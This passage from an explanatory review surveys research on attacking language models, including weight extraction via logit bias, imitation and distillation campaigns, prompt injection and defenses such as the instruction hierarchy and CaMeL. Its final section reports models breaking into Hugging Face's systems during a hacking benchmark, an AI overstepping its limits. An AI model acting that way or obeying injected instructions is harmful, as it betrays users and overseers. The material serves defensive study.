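Suppose a toy model has five tokens and two hidden dimensions, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). A prompt that produces h = (1, 2) gives the scores (1, 2, 3, 4, −1), one that produces h = (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 7, 2), and one that produces h = (5, 0) gives (5, 0, 5, 10, 5). The adversary sees only the scores, but can work out that the third list is twice the second minus the first. Any further list will also be a combination of the first two. A matrix with these lists as its columns therefore has rank 2, however many lists are added, so the hidden state must have two dimensions.

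The first two lists also partly reveal W. Placed side by side, they equal W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. The adversary cannot determine that matrix, because many different pairs of W and h give the same scores.

On a real model, the adversary sends more random prompts than the model has hidden dimensions. Rounding errors obscure the matrix's exact rank, so the researchers instead looked for a sharp drop in its singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On a version of Pythia with 2,048 hidden dimensions, the method estimated 2,047.

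The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned the score of every token. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a feature called logit bias. The researchers recovered the full list of scores by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five. They spent $4 on OpenAI's ada model and $12 on babbage, and found that the models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's entire last layer would cost thousands of dollars, and did not do it.

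After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. As one defense, the researchers suggest forbidding customers from using logit bias and seeing log probabilities in the same query. That would make the attack about ten times as expensive, but they showed that it can work with logit bias alone. A deeper fix would change the shape of the final layer so that the scores no longer had such a low rank, but this would require considerably more computation.

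Carlini and colleagues took only one layer of the model. They saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, where the calculations are nonlinear. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than the older method of copying a model's behavior without recovering its weights.

### Stealing by imitation

An adversary can imitate a model by sending it many inputs, collecting the outputs and training another model on the pairs. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) did this to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They measured quality in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Bing scored 32.9 on translating English news into German, and its imitation scored 32.4. The other imitations were just as close, and the researchers estimated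 that the German training data cost as little as $10.

The researchers also used the copies to attack the originals. They had full access to their own imitation models, so they could search for damaging inputs with the gradient method from the trigger-phrase work. Many of these inputs also worked on the real services. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a plea for help made Google translate the temperature into German as 22°C, which is room temperature. As a defense, the researchers had a service return slightly altered translations, chosen to mislead an imitator's training. This made the copies worse, but it also made the service slower and its translations less accurate.

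After ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Arnav Gudibande, Wallace and Charlie Snell, who contributed equally, tested this claim with colleagues in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

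On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, however, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned to use lists in the same places as ChatGPT and to sound as authoritative, and the crowd workers often missed its errors. But when the researchers trained it on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose to 27, so copying one narrow ability had worked, much as it had in translation.

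Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a much stronger base model had little to fear from broad imitation, and that open developers should build better base models instead. They also noted that they had tried only simple methods. For example, they had not used ChatGPT to grade an imitator's answers during reinforcement learning or chosen their queries cleverly.

### Rival laboratories as imitators

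Companies now usually refer to imitation as distillation, a term that also covers the ordinary practice of training a small model on the outputs of a larger model the company owns. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, the approach that the Berkeley researchers had not tested.

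In September 2026, OpenAI described a similar campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators tried to make OpenAI's models reveal their protected reasoning, which is the working a model produces before its final answer and which OpenAI keeps from users. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. Wallace had warned in his lecture that a model that explains itself is easier to copy, and a full record of its reasoning would give an imitator a very detailed explanation.

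The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make a broader accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They name six companies and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They say it has significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their training costs.

If these accounts are right, the broad reading of the 2023 paper, that imitation is no great threat to a leading laboratory, has not held up, though its experimental results have held up better. The accused laboratories train strong base models of their own, and Anthropic says they targeted particular abilities, which is where imitation worked in 2023. Scale may explain part of the difference. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would be 16 billion tokens, over a hundred times the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments. But Anthropic attributes only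 about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which on the same assumption is roughly as much data as the Berkeley group used. If DeepSeek gained much from them, it was probably because of what it asked for.

It is uncertain how much any of these laboratories gained. Anthropic counts exchanges and accounts but does not measure how much rivals' models improved. It also has an interest in the answer, since it sells the model it says others copied and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. A convincing test would be to train the same base model with and without the distilled data, as the Berkeley researchers did on a small scale, but only the accused laboratories have the models and data to do this.

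Defenders still have to trade output quality against protection, as they did in 2020. Anthropic is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The earlier defense for translation services had the same aim but lowered translation quality. Anthropic also looks for coordinated accounts and repetitive requests. Blocking accounts doesn't lower output quality, but Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and says that new accounts replace the ones it bans.

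## The instruction hierarchy and the dispute over training models to resist attacks

The main defense Wallace has worked on addresses attacks that arrive as text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) base it on a comparison with operating systems. An operating system runs its core code in "kernel mode", with access to any file or device, and gives ordinary programs fewer rights. They argue that language models run every instruction as if in kernel mode, so a sentence on a web page can carry as much authority as the developer's system message. They see this as an underlying cause of prompt injection, jailbreaks and attempts to make a model reveal its system message.

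### Teaching a model whom to obey

The instruction hierarchy ranks the system message first, the user's messages second and the outputs of tools, such as search results and emails, last. A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and the model should follow it. For example, a bot that sells cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks. An instruction is "misaligned" if it contradicts a higher-ranked one or has nothing to do with it, like a physics question to the car bot. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can carry on with its task, and otherwise refuse.

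To train this behavior, developers need many examples of conflicting instructions, each with a correct answer. The researchers had language models write both the instructions and the answers. For aligned instructions, they used a method they call context synthesis. They had a model answer a whole request c with several parts, then split the request into pieces c₁ and c₂ at different levels of the hierarchy. The answer y comes from p(y | c), and training raises p(y | c₁, c₂), so the model learns to respond as if one trusted source had made the whole request.

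For misaligned instructions they used the opposite method, context ignorance. When an attacker has added an instruction a to a conversation s, the model first generates an answer y from p(y | s), without seeing a. Training then raises p(y | s, a), the probability that the model gives the same answer when a is present.

For an email assistant, the request "draft a three-sentence reply in Spanish" is split into a system message that limits replies to three sentences and a user message that asks for Spanish. The right answer is the one the model gave to the original request. In another case, the user asks to hear the latest email, which proposes a meeting at ten and then orders the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The right answer is whatever the model would have said if the email had contained only the meeting proposal.

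To produce attacks hidden in web pages, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write the injections, rewarding it for confusing the first model. This method descends from the 2019 search for trigger phrases. They also treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned. That rule is crude, since a user may well want an agent to follow the installation steps on a page, and the researchers list it among the things to refine.

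They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing it with a copy fine-tuned without the hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63 percent on the main tests and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract a password. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well.

Over-refusal got worse on two tests, one made up of innocent questions about the system message and the other of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The researchers had built both tests to catch this fault and did not expect ordinary users to notice it. More seriously, the attacks came from fixed collections, so nobody was adapting them to the new model. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

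### From three levels to five

OpenAI announced in July 2024 that GPT-4o mini was its first model to use the method. It has since reserved the system message for the model's provider and given application developers their own level between the system message and the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, published a set of training tasks for this four-level version. Wallace is not an author, though they thank him for feedback. Xiao and Beutel from the 2024 paper are, as are Nasr and Kandpal. They define obedience as a calculation on sets. B₀ is the set of all possible answers, and Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top:

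Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for Spanish, the model may give any answer in Spanish that doesn't reveal the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no answer satisfies both instructions, so the model disregards the user's. This definition is more lenient than the 2024 version, since it lets the car bot answer the physics question unless a higher-level instruction forbids it.

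The tasks are deliberately easy, so that failures reflect poor handling of conflicting instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. A short program grades each answer, because a model acting as grader can be fooled. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails gets a limited number of tries against the current version of the defender and learns from the grader which ones worked. Other tasks only look like attacks, and the defender fails if it refuses them. One example is a request for a password that the system message marks as not confidential. The trained model's helpfulness score in safety-sensitive conversations was 0.773 with these tasks and 0.613 without them.

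Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its score rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, but only from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. The internal test is also a fixed set, so a perfect score shows only that those particular attacks stopped working. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary use, where its answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 in 66 percent of comparisons, down from 71.

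Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, extended the ranking to five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data from tools. Five levels make ten pairs that can conflict, and some conflicts are more dangerous than others. Their training shows the model a good and a bad answer to each conflict and demands a larger preference for the good one when more is at stake. The extra margin is

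δ(i, j) = α (j − i)(4 − i)

where level i should win, level j is trying to override it, and the levels run from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom. With their α of 0.3, a tool output that tries to override the platform's rules gets a margin of 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. One that tries to override the user gets 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3.

Training raised the share of conflicts that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters resolved correctly from 24.5 percent to 83.8 percent. That overstates the gain, because the original model gave no answer to half of the specially formatted prompts. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as plain text, the original model scored 66.0 percent and the trained model 79.3 percent. The weighting mainly reduced over-refusal, which was 5.7 percent with it and 12.0 percent with equal margins. Bolliger and Jäger did not test adaptive attacks (those designed with knowledge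 of the defense), and they advise against relying on the method alone to stop a motivated attacker.

### Can a learned habit be a security boundary?

Wallace and colleagues cite SQL injection as a precedent, a problem that engineers solved by no longer treating user input as privileged instructions. In an SQL injection, a careless website runs a visitor's text as a database command. The fix is a parameterized query, in which the site sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The command is fixed before the blank is filled, so the database can only treat the text as a value.

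In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls it dangerous to compare the two attacks. Databases are designed to handle commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands. He lists training models to prioritize instructions among the methods that try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, and he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that outsiders can always trick into misusing its powers.

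His argument is convincing about guarantees but less so about rates. The robustness gains from hierarchy training show that models learn to treat text differently depending on where it came from. Developers can also build some of the separation into the model. Bolliger and Jäger add a signal to every token's embedding that identifies the token's level in the hierarchy, and in one version of their method, removing that signal raised over-refusal from 2.4 to 57.6 percent. Unlike a database, however, the model still has to learn what to do with the signal.

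Critics therefore describe such training as patch-style robustness, which resists known attacks and leaves the underlying weakness in place. The problem shows in the objective of adversarial training, the standard method of training on attacks:

minimize over f: E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

The model f should have a low loss L, measured against the right answer y, even on the worst alteration t of each input x. But the maximum covers only T, the set of alterations the developer has thought of or can search. For images, T might be every change too faint to see, whereas nobody can specify the set of all misleading emails.

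A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has long said that 99 percent is a failing grade in application security. If a defense has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

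Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack their models and paid bounties for success, usually $510 shared among everyone who broke a given combination of model and task type. Only 0.4 percent of attempts on the hierarchy-trained model worked. But the attackers made 52 attempts per task on average and succeeded on 11.7 percent of tasks, compared with 36.2 percent on the original GPT-5-Mini. Whether that improvement is large depends on the application, because a chatbot that occasionally reveals a practice password does little harm, while an agent with access to a bank account could do a lot.

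Published defenses have fared worse than first reported. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 of them, most with success rates above 90 percent. The instruction hierarchy was not one of the 12, but Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against their finished defender, and the attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training.

### Securing the system around the model

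Developers can limit the damage if a model obeys the wrong person. David C recommends restricting the system's actions with deterministic software. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that reads a stranger's email could not then forward the user's inbox, however persuasive the email was. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack.

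The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, proposed in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the design starts from Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern of 2023. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only fill in values the program needs. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

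Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the invoice in the latest email to the address given there. The plan is to read the email, extract the invoice and the address, and send the invoice to that address. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the email cannot add one. The attacker can still corrupt a value, for example by making the second model extract the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin, and the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy before sending anything. It might block the email or ask the user to confirm.

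*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. However, the protection is only as good as the policies, which someone has to write. The design is also a poor fit for tasks where untrusted text should shape the plan, such as working through a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. It does not address jailbreaks, because it treats the user as trusted.

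Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about misuse by users in their 2024 essay "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property". They argue that a model asked for a persuasive email does not have the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, because the difference lies in who sends the email and why. They would rather put the defenses where that context is available, such as in an email provider's filters.

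Wallace and colleagues call their training complementary to such safeguards, and mention asking the user to approve certain actions. The later results give that reply some support. When Guo and colleagues had the same model also check its own answers for violations, the share of tasks on which human attackers succeeded fell from 11.7 to 7.1 percent, and the trained attacker model made much slower progress. An application that needs a firm guarantee about a particular action still has to get it from the surrounding software. Training is more useful where no policy can list the bad outcomes in advance, such as when an injected sentence subtly slants a summary.

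### More time to reason

A second reply is that models can become more robust without training on attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), with Wallace eighth of eleven authors, studied OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in writing before they answer. They varied how much the models reasoned and did no adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page containing planted instructions. In both, attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, and in many settings the success rate approached zero.

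The same tendency appeared with forty human attackers, who needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, though the three settings in between hardly differed. Additional reasoning also generally improves a model's ordinary work, whereas most defenses make it somewhat worse.

Extra reasoning did not help against every attack. It did little against requests for harmful information when an attacker model could rephrase them. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, after which answering might not break the rules at all. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this difficulty, and thinking longer does not supply the missing context. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. A "think less" attack got o1-mini to cut its reasoning short, which made it more vulnerable, though o1-preview resisted better. The researchers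 use the term "nerd sniping" for the opposite problem, in which a model gets stuck in unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones.

Other groups have found further conditions on when extra reasoning makes models more robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw the benefit in smaller open models too, but found that more reasoning makes a model less robust if the intermediate steps are exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance because its developers trained it on attacks, so reasoning is a poor substitute for such training. Zaremba and colleagues make a similar point about the hierarchy. They say a safe model must be able to tell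 data from instructions and distinguish instructions of different rank, and their experiments test only how well a model applies rules it already knows.

### When the model is the intruder

Both sides of this dispute treat the model as the target of an attack. But OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that academic researchers designed and Wallace co-authored. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but a threat model that places every adversary outside the model would not have covered this danger in any case.
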